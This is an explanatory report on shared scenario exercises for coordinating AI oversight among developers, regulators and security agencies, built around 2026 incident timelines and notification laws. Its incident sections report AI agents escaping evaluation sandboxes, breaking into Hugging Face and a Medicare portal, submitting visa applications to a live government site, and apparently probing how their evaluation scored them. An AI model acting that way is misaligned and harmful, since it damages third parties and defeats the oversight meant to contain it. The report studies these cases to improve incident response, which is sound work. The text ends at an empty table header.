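# Shared scenario exercises and the coordination of AI oversight among developers, regulators and security agencies

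## What is a shared scenario exercise?

A shared scenario exercise is an event or study in which several organisations work through the same imagined events and compare or revise their plans. Armed forces, emergency services, banks and oil companies have used such exercises for decades. More recently, people in AI companies and governments have become interested in using them for the oversight of advanced AI. That oversight falls to the developers that train the most capable models, the regulators that can set or enforce rules on them, and the security agencies responsible for intelligence, defence, cyber defence and the investigation of threats to the state. These groups depend on one another in an emergency, but their aims partly conflict.

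An Australian incident in 2026 illustrates the problem. Early on 19 June, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The American developer OpenAI was running the agent internally to research medical spending. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and Australia's AI Safety Institute and its National Cyber Security Coordinator heard of the matter on 19 September. These dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on emails and text messages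 that a minister tabled in parliament. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* reports that the government gave a later date for the intrusion, 18 July.

OpenAI had to decide whom to tell, when, and with how much evidence. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, OpenAI said it spent the time between August and September "validating and investigating the facts", and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called both the delay and the choice of mailbox unacceptable. A developer can also send an early notice and correct it later, though waiting for certainty has some merit. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, sent an early notice in July 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a first notice with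 limited findings, followed over two weeks by corrections to the length of the attack, the datasets involved and the third parties at fault. He thinks the first notice claimed the right amount. Early notice works only if the recipient expects corrections and knows what to do in the meantime.

Someone could have put these questions to OpenAI and the Australian agencies beforehand, when a wrong answer would have done no harm. The aim would have been plan integration, which means changing the plans of separate organisations so that each one's actions, timings and assumptions fit the others'. Instead, the Australian government took up the questions afterwards. The *Terms of Reference* for the review that followed, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), list reporting thresholds and pathways, the agencies' roles, and the duty of AI firms to notify and cooperate.

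### Forms of exercise

The slowest form is the scenario study, which develops several long-range futures over weeks or months to inform strategy. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), sets out the usual steps. The organisers agree on a question, interview people who know the field, collect signs of change and work out which forces matter most. They then write four scenarios based on these forces and test each policy against all four to see where it works and where it needs changing. GO-Science recommends looking 10 or 20 years ahead, and suggests 10 to 20 participants and several weeks. A team with less time can use existing scenarios and do the testing in a day. The study mainly requires senior people's time. It produces a set of futures and a judgement on which policies work across them, but it doesn't teach participants whom to contact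 in an emergency.

Organisers use shorter exercises for that. American emergency managers share a vocabulary for them, which comes from the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Doctrine* (2020). The programme, known as HSEEP, has seven types of exercise, which are either discussion-based or operations-based, according to the California Hospital Association's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill*.

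A tabletop exercise belongs to the first group. It lasts hours or days, and participants talk through their decisions in a crisis without operating real systems. Yale New Haven Health's *Exercise Types* puts the typical length at four to eight hours. The exercise needs only a room, a prepared story and a day of everyone's time, and it produces a list of gaps and disagreements. Its weakness is that people describe what they would do rather than doing it. If OpenAI and Services Australia had held a tabletop exercise in the spring of 2026, somebody would probably have said "the company notifies the agency", everyone would have agreed, and the unwatched mailbox would have gone unnoticed unless someone thought to ask for the address.

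In a functional exercise, the people in charge do their jobs using their actual procedures, while the organisers simulate the rest. Yale New Haven Health also gives four to eight hours for this type, though it can run for several days. A full-scale exercise adds what NACCHO, the American association of local health officials, calls "boots on the ground", such as firefighters who decontaminate mock victims. According to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, full-scale exercises need more support than any other type because the sites are large, many things happen at once and someone has to monitor safety. An exercise for an AI incident would not need most of this. A developer could send a clearly marked test notice to a government agency and time the response, which would have exposed the mailbox problem within two days. The greater burdens are the interruption of real work and the embarrassment.

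In a system-wide exercise, the organiser gives every firm the same imagined shock, and each firm submits the actions it intends to take. The organiser then works out the combined effect of those actions and may send the result back to the firms for another round of responses. Financial authorities have used this form for market crises. It reveals errors that no firm can see alone. For example, five developers might each have a sound plan to call the same outside forensics company after a break-in, but the company has staff for only two cases. This form requires a lot of analysis, and firms must be willing to show the organiser what they would really do.

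All these forms need a sponsor, the body that pays for the exercise, convenes it or sets its questions. The sponsor's funding affects the method. Hermann writes in *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* that most major exercises of American fire departments run on federal grants, and that every grant-funded exercise has to follow HSEEP.

A facilitator runs the discussion and controls its pace, largely through injects, which are new pieces of information given to players during the exercise to force a decision. In an invented exercise on the Medicare case, the facilitator might begin with a log entry showing that an agent ran commands on a foreign server. The developer's team says it would investigate before telling anyone. The facilitator's first inject is that a journalist has the story and will publish in two hours. A second inject, given only to the agency, is that its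 technicians rate the flaw as low impact (as those at Services Australia in fact did), so the two teams now have different views of how serious the matter is. Afterwards someone writes the after-action report, which records what the exercise showed and normally lists corrective actions with owners and dates. An instruction to two named officers to exchange direct phone numbers by 1 March is a better entry than "improve communication" because anybody can check whether it was done on time.

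### Two lineages

Tabletop and operational exercises descend from the war game. In 1824 a Prussian officer, Georg von Reisswitz, published rules for a game in which two sides moved troops over a map and an umpire judged the results, telling each side only what its commander could have known. In modern exercises the facilitator, who supplies the injects, does the umpire's job. During the Cold War the practice spread to civil defence, and from 1954 the US government held yearly drills, called Operation Alert, for an imagined nuclear attack. After the attacks of September 2001 the new Department of Homeland Security paid states to prepare for terrorism, and its *HSEEP Volume I* and companion manuals gave them a standard method of planning, running and evaluating exercises. Rival states had also begun to use exercises to reassure each other. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*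 (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) mentions the practice of inviting foreign observers to military exercises that might otherwise look threatening. The workshop behind the paper, which OpenAI hosted with a laboratory at Berkeley, included tabletop exercises in its list of confidence-building measures for AI.

The scenario study also has Cold War origins, but it was developed in business. *Using Scenarios in Public Policy* (Menzies and Middleton, 2020) traces it to Herman Kahn, who wrote geopolitical scenarios for a world with several nuclear powers, and then to Pierre Wack, who brought the technique to the oil company Shell. Shell used scenarios to anticipate the oil crises of the early 1970s and came through them in better shape than its competitors. Wack wanted managers to share a picture of the changed world, since otherwise their separate decisions would end in "management anarchy". The hope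 for AI oversight is similar, but Shell's managers all answered to one company, while OpenAI and the Australian agencies do not. Wack also distrusted scenario-building by groups, which he called a "dangerous trap" because it pulled everyone towards conventional thinking. He preferred to interview people in workshops and leave the writing to experts. Paul Schoemaker, a later theorist of the method, did not want to entrust it entirely to an intellectual elite. Schoemaker seems to have the better case when separate organisations have to change their own plans, because an expert can write a good scenario without learning what a security agency would do in it.

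### What each party brings

Developers hold the technical knowledge. Only OpenAI could search the records of its own agents, and National Herald reported that Katy Gallagher, the Australian minister for government services, said officials had no clear understanding of what the agent had done until the company briefed them. But a company may fail to use what it knows. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that one of its teams noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and that the evaluation continued after an alert in June. A developer also sees only its own part of an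 incident. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it, and OpenAI realised that the agents were its own on 20 July, when it asked for help in revoking stolen credentials.

Regulators bring the legal power to demand information and punish those who withhold it, but only where a law covers the case. In Australia, disclosure was voluntary at the time of the Medicare incident, and both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for rapid notification of incidents, independent evaluation of models and a new regulator able to impose "significant penalties". Piper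 Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the announcement does not give a starting date or a threshold for which companies would be covered. The regulator would get its technical expertise from the AI Safety Institute. Europe already has reporting rules, but The Next Web pointed out that they may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

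A regulator's legal power also makes an exercise riskier for companies, which may reveal weaknesses to a body that can fine them. Piper Alderman notes that the Australian announcement omits "limited use" protections, which restrict what authorities may do with information a company discloses in an incident report.

Security agencies contribute threat intelligence, or knowledge of who is attacking whom and how. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, and its warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises. No single developer has such a wide view of attacks. However, an agency cannot see inside a developer's training runs, and much of what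 it knows is secret, so it can share only part of it with a company. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, learned of the Medicare break-in from Services Australia and then had to ask OpenAI for the context. Albanese wanted the inquiry to find out why his security agencies had not detected the intrusion themselves.

### A test of coordination

Coordination has occurred when the organisations' actions fit together better after an exercise because something has changed in their plans, their contacts, their conduct or their agreed triggers (the events at which one party must tell another or act). Participants' reports that the day was useful do not show this, because people may leave pleased and go back to the plans they had before. For OpenAI and Australia, a changed trigger might be a promise to call within 24 hours of finding that an agent has run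 commands on a government server. A changed contact would be a duty officer's number in place of a public mailbox.

Of these kinds of evidence, plans are the easiest to produce and the weakest. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) recorded that 82 per cent of the government entities it counted said they had an incident response plan. Yet two years before OpenAI's email arrived at Services Australia, ANAO's auditors found the agency's arrangements only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). Conduct in a later incident or an unannounced test is much stronger evidence, but it is much rarer.

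GO-Science concedes that it will be hard to prove afterwards that a new idea or an avoided mistake came from futures work, and Menzies and Middleton found that very few people had tried to evaluate the quality or impact of scenarios. Organisations also change for other reasons. In response to a real break-in, the Medicare incident, the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider compulsory, time-bound reporting. Crediting an exercise with a change requires at least a record that the exercise revealed the gap, and a plan or contact list from before the exercise to compare with the one from after.

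## Who oversees advanced AI, and how well did they coordinate in 2026?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have their headquarters in the United States, where by December 2026 oversight of advanced AI was divided among a testing centre, the National Security Agency (NSA), a White House task force, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and several states. Most of these bodies could ask a developer for help and some could punish one, but few could make a developer report an accident promptly.

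On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The official term is much broader than "superintelligence" in philosophy and AI research, where it usually means a machine far more capable than any human. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), SI covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI, and the rules on security, privacy and purchasing stay as they were. That may change, because the order also called for a proposed federal definition of SI within 60 days, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported. Several offices also have new names, so a contact list from the summer may be out of date.

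### Testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested AI models for the government since before the current administration. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it their models before public release, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

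Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can look for national security risks that the safeguards would hide. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* explains that experts from other agencies can join through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce, and that the agreements also provide for tests after release. But the centre has no permanent legal standing, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would provide it. Its leadership has also been unsteady. Tom's Hardware reported that Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post of director within four days amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic, and that Chris Fall then became director.

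In June the president created a second channel, in which the NSA has the leading role. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins with classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, and they then jointly choose which trusted partners get the model early. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it as authority for compulsory licensing.

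In the White House text, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", which can be much earlier than the public release that several news reports cite. Anthropic, for instance, began giving its Mythos model to selected organisations in April so that they could strengthen their defences before it became widely available. Under the order's wording, the government could examine such a model before those organisations received it. The 30-day period was a compromise. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that Trump called off a signing ceremony in May because he feared the order would hold American companies back against China.

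The same order called for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, were to form it with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its members would avoid duplicating one another's searches, confirm the vulnerabilities they found and decide which to fix first. This is the part of the order closest to plan integration, because it concerns who does what and in which sequence.

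Outsiders know little about how the review programme works. The administration said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the measures used in testing or the starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that officials invited companies to discuss it the next day. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Two weeks earlier, DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

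There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since an adversary would learn from a published threshold what the US government considers dangerous, and developers might be tempted to train a model to stay just below it. The case for hiding the participants and procedures is weaker, because an organisation that has just been attacked by an AI agent would want to know whether the government had already examined the model.

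Different parts of the US government can also act at odds with each other. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary moved to remove its products from military work. Business Standard reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, kept working with Anthropic. An exercise with a single player for the US government would miss this division.

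### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment and to prevent them from gaining access to outside systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

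Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the signatories as writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply and still produce results that no one can compare. They did promise to meet regularly to develop standards.

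The Accord also covers a different set of companies from CAISI's agreements. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft does have a testing agreement. Meta signed the Accord but was not among the five companies with testing agreements in May. More importantly for coordination, all four layers of control operate inside a company or under contract to it, and none of them requires telling a victim or a government agency that something has gone wrong.

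The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, took up that omission. Trump announced it on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The vice president and the defence secretary are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, also take part as outsiders.

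The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. That started a 120-day period to settle how the government should deal with the technology, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The period will end on 12 February 2027. The final report is to cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation might do. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to the Hindustan Times.

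Members have divided some of the work. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the Accord. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. The president's science advisers will write a separate study of risks to critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and what the Force calls "model control and accountability". Stan adds that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Democrats in Congress doubted that a task force could replace enforceable safeguards, and one, Lori Trahan, complained that it lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority.

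In October, it was unclear even whether developers had to report incidents. On 9 October the Force described disclosure as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but Aydogan (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the Force named no penalty or means of enforcement. Eight days later Clayton discussed the subject on television, and MeriTalk (2026) described the Force as still considering mandatory reporting. The 9 October statement is probably best understood as a strong request from people who control contracts and investigations. A company might well comply, but its lawyers could not look up what the request covers or when the time to report begins.

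On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published a list of ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while a company is training or testing AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the list's central term, "SI control incident", means an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near-miss falls short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies advise companies to grade incidents by severity, hold drills, set up channels for outsiders to report problems and arrange independent audits.

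Under the definition, if an outsider hijacks an agent and directs it to break into a system, the break-in is not primarily a control incident, because the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed. This distinction makes sense for engineers who want to know whether the agent itself departed from its task. In the first hours, however, the victim suffers the same harm either way, and the developer may not know whether the agent was hijacked. A reporting system that relied on the definition would need to accept notices before anyone had established the cause.

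### Enforcers, states and foreign bodies

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends enforcement priorities and acts as the department's main contact with the White House's Force. Its members include representatives of the FBI and the National Security Division. The task force has asked prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. The National Law Review (2026) expects this to slow investigations somewhat and to give companies' lawyers another office to approach. The arrangement could also prevent two prosecutors from making conflicting demands of a developer that is still trying to contain an incident.

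The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had begun its own investigation. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the investigation covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Four days later the commission's chairman joined the leadership of the Force, which asks the same companies to be candid.

State law fills some of the gaps in federal law. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main federal rule on cyber incidents, which would normally require reports within 72 hours, was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). That rule would apply to operators of critical infrastructure, who are more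 likely to be harmed by an AI agent than to have developed it.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers than CAISSI. It supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand information and impose fines. Its powers over models that a company runs only internally are less clear. The UK AI Security Institute's position is closer to CAISSI's. Its technical experts test models by agreement with developers, but it cannot compel access or impose fines.

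Suppose that in December 2026 a developer discovered that its agent had broken into a hospital in California. The developer would have to consider calling the hospital, the state's emergency office, CISA's reporting portal, the FBI, Michael's system if it was ready, and CAISSI, which might have tested the model. Each could make use of an early call. Unless they had agreed beforehand on the order of the calls, the developer would have to work it out with its lawyers during the emergency, and each agency might assume that another had told the hospital.

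### Four incidents

The incidents of 2026 show what happened without such an agreement. Besides OpenAI's break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, two cases involved other developers. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had breached real organisations during tests run by Irregular, a security contractor. In May and August, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications to the State Department's live website. All dates in the table are in 2026, and a dash means that no date is available.

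| Incident | Event | Discovery by the developer | Notice to the victim | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had found the attack itself by 16 July | — | 16 July by Hugging Face; 26 August, reports by OpenAI and outside investigators |
| Irregular's tests (Anthropic, Meta, Google) | From April in Anthropic's case | — | — | — | 30 July (Anthropic) to about 19 September |
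| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June, American date | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September to Services Australia; other agencies heard on 19 September | — |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | — | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October |

The consequences differed considerably. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests, and that software released by one of the models ran on 15 systems. The State Department processed none of the 20 incomplete visa applications it received and found its own systems uncompromised, so for the department the incident was a nuisance. The visa case is still a good test of coordination, because the developer had to recognise that its model had reached a real government service and then find the right official to tell.

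### Where the time went

In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's email. As many as 55 of those days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the break-in. Better monitoring of the company's own agents might have shortened that initial delay, but a better agreement with Australia would not have.

The remaining 29 days are harder to judge. A company should check its facts before telling a foreign government that it has broken into a health system, but Hugging Face published a first notice only three days after the attack on it ended. The dates are consistent with both a careful investigation and a company putting off an embarrassing call. OpenAI reported the break-in without a legal duty to do so at the time, which counts against the idea that it meant to hide the matter altogether but doesn't explain why it waited until September to give the first notice.

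Another nine days passed before other Australian agencies heard of the break-in. This could happen without a bad motive on either side. The delay arose mostly because the company had no agreed recipient for its message and the agency apparently had no rule for passing such a message on quickly.

Hugging Face, the victim, acted faster than OpenAI, the developer. Hugging Face could not search the records of the companies that might have been running the agents, and OpenAI took four days after the public announcement to recognise them as its own. An agreed procedure for asking every developer whether the agents were its own might have shortened the search. The procedure would also have to specify how quickly each developer must answer and what it may withhold if they were not.

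OpenAI had lost more time before the attack, when it let the evaluation that led to the attack continue despite warnings in May and June. The events that prompted those warnings would probably have counted as at least near-misses under the definitions the agencies published in October. The company seems to have lacked a working rule that required a pause after such a warning. Pressure to finish the evaluation may have contributed, but the sequence of events is not enough to establish that.

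The tests by Irregular raise a different problem, because a contractor stood between each developer and the organisations its models breached. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July gave the contractor's other clients a reason to examine their own tests, yet the last of the three companies' disclosures came about seven weeks later. The search may have taken that long, a warning may have travelled slowly between the contractor and its clients, or a company may have hesitated to publish. The publication dates fit all three explanations, so choosing between them would require knowing when each company learned of its breach and when it told the organisation concerned. A contract could settle in advance whether the tester or the developer notifies any organisation that is breached.

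Anthropic's visa applications are similarly hard to classify. The company told the State Department about them at least 38 days after the last application and more than four months after the first. Without the date of discovery, it is impossible to tell how much of that delay came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives a company a motive to delay bad news but also a legal reason not to conceal it. It reported directly to the affected department and published an account the next day, though Aydogan notes that the account did not name the systems involved.

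### What worked

The official response to the visa case was fast. MeriTalk reported Clayton as saying that the Force immediately told Anthropic to assist the affected organisations, help repair their systems and prevent a repetition. Within eight days of the notice to the State Department, the government had given Michael the job of designing a reporting process, and its agencies had published their joint practices. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks this sequence may matter more than the applications themselves. That is a fair point if the process ends up with a working address and someone on duty to read the reports. The agencies had presumably begun writing the ten practices before October, so the incident probably had less to do with them than the dates suggest.

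Outside investigation also worked after the Hugging Face attack. On 26 August METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, published findings alongside OpenAI's report. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. This gave Hugging Face and the authorities an account from someone other than the company at fault. But it came six weeks after the attack, soon enough to change plans but far too late to contain damage. Such an investigation also requires the developer to open its records. The Accord's external auditors could make this access routine, although each company will choose its own auditors and presumably pay them.

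The best example of coordination came at the end of the year. American developers had found that their models could weaken some of the cryptography that protects digital communications, and they told the government. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director then assessed the findings with the companies. On 2 December they said in a joint statement that the advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat, but that industry and government should replace older systems faster. The agencies did not say which cryptographic systems were affected, according to The Paypers (2026).

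The other announcements supported the same course of action. The NSA advised operators of national security systems to strengthen their encryption and to isolate and monitor whatever they could not fix at once, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others publicly backed the change. The announcements differed in tone, however. The NSA spoke of a "significant threat", while Anthropic said that its results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, according to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*. The statements are compatible if the NSA meant the coming years and Anthropic meant the present, but a bank's security officer who read only one might have misjudged how urgent the work was.

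This was an easier case than Medicare. The developers had found a weakness in technology that everyone uses, and they could report it without admitting that their own agents had harmed anyone. No attack was under way, so there was time for a joint assessment. Nearly everyone also gained from a calm announcement, including the companies that would sell the upgrades. The agencies and developers showed that they can examine a technical danger together and agree on what to tell the public. In August, OpenAI's security team had the less pleasant task of telling a foreign government about OpenAI's own mistake, and it did not have a direct number for anyone.

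## How can an exercise join separate plans into one?

OpenAI could have got a direct number for Services Australia without an exercise, by asking for one. Exercises are more useful for finding conflicts between plans, which no organisation can see by looking only at its own. For example, a developer may reasonably plan to wipe a hacked server that an investigator reasonably plans to examine. Unless they compare plans beforehand, they will discover the conflict only after the developer has wiped the server.

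### From separate plans to a joint one

Joining the plans starts before the exercise, when each organisation writes down what it would do. A useful entry states a trigger, an action, a time and an assumption about somebody else. A developer might write that if it confirms a theft of model weights, its head of security will cancel all access keys within an hour, on the assumption that its cloud provider keeps a record of who used them. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Planners can easily leave out the assumption because it seems obvious to them, but it is the part that other organisations can correct.

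All the organisations then face the same events. Each team writes its answers before it hears the others, so nobody can adjust a plan to suit what the most senior person has just said. The facilitator should insist that the answers name people and give times in hours.

The organiser puts the answers into a grid, with a row for each event and a column for each organisation, and checks that every assumption in one column is matched by an action in another. This reveals four kinds of mismatch. A gap is an action that somebody relies on and nobody plans to take. A role is duplicated when two organisations intend to do the same job, which wastes staff time or produces conflicting answers. Actions are contradictory when they cannot both succeed, as with the wiped server. Timing is impossible when people have to act before the information or help they need can arrive.

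Adding up the delays at each step reveals many impossible timings. Suppose a developer needs 12 hours to confirm a theft, its lawyers need 6 hours to approve a notice, and the agency takes 36 hours to open the email, as Services Australia nearly did. The agency then can't act before hour 54, even if its plan calls for action on the first day.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the attorney general's claim that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, an outside agency that assumed the danger ended at detection would have been wrong by two hours.

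The organiser sorts the mismatches by type because each type needs a different repair. A gap needs someone to take on the missing action. A duplicated role needs a lead organisation, although some duplication, such as two independent ways of warning a hospital, may be worth keeping. Contradictory actions need a rule about which comes first, or a different action that serves both purposes. If the timing is impossible, the parties can speed up a step, postpone the deadline or agree on a default action that someone can take without waiting.

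The owners named in the after-action report are responsible for revising their plans, because the organiser has no power to rewrite those of a company or an agency. A second run then tests whether the revised plans fit together. It should use altered events, because people could get through the old ones by remembering the answers. It may also show that a revision has caused a new conflict, which is one reason financial authorities have used two rounds in some exercises.

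### Deadlines that the law already sets

Statutes set some of the timings in the grid. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency, within 24 hours.

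New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident but has a shorter ordinary deadline. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the amendment's text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers have 72 hours to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. This wording makes it much harder for a company still investigating to argue, as it could in California, that it had not yet "discovered" anything.

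Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to the July 2025 version promise to send the EU AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of its weights.

Under the two state laws, by contrast, unauthorised copying of the weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A company whose best model was stolen would not have to tell either state about the theft itself until it had led to an injury or to catastrophic harm, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

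At a hearing on 10 August 2026, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. In the enacted text, however, that exclusion appears in only one of the four categories of incident, the one covering models that deceive their developer. A simpler explanation for the official's answer is that the attack caused no injury or catastrophic damage.

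The definition may change. OpenAI itself called for amendments to SB 53 in August (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government is told enough about serious incidents (*Trust but Verify*, 2026). Until the legislature changes the definition, participants have to plan with the existing one and decide for themselves which incidents to report that fall outside it.

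If the definition had been wider, the present deadlines would have made a difference in the Medicare case. Counted from 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had the break-in on record, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August and California's 15 days on 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. The penalties are unlikely to deter anyone, though. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, as National Law Review notes, and $3 million for a repeated violation in New York. Both laws define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so California's maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue.

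### A constructed example: 72 hours after a theft

This hypothetical example is set in March 2027, when the RAISE Act will be in force. A Californian developer keeps its best model with a commercial cloud provider, sells access to it in New York and has signed the EU Code. The regulator is the New York office that receives reports under the RAISE Act, and the cyber-defence agency is federal. The table shows the teams' answers from the first run, before any team has seen the others' plans.

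| Event | Developer | Regulator | Cyber-defence agency | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
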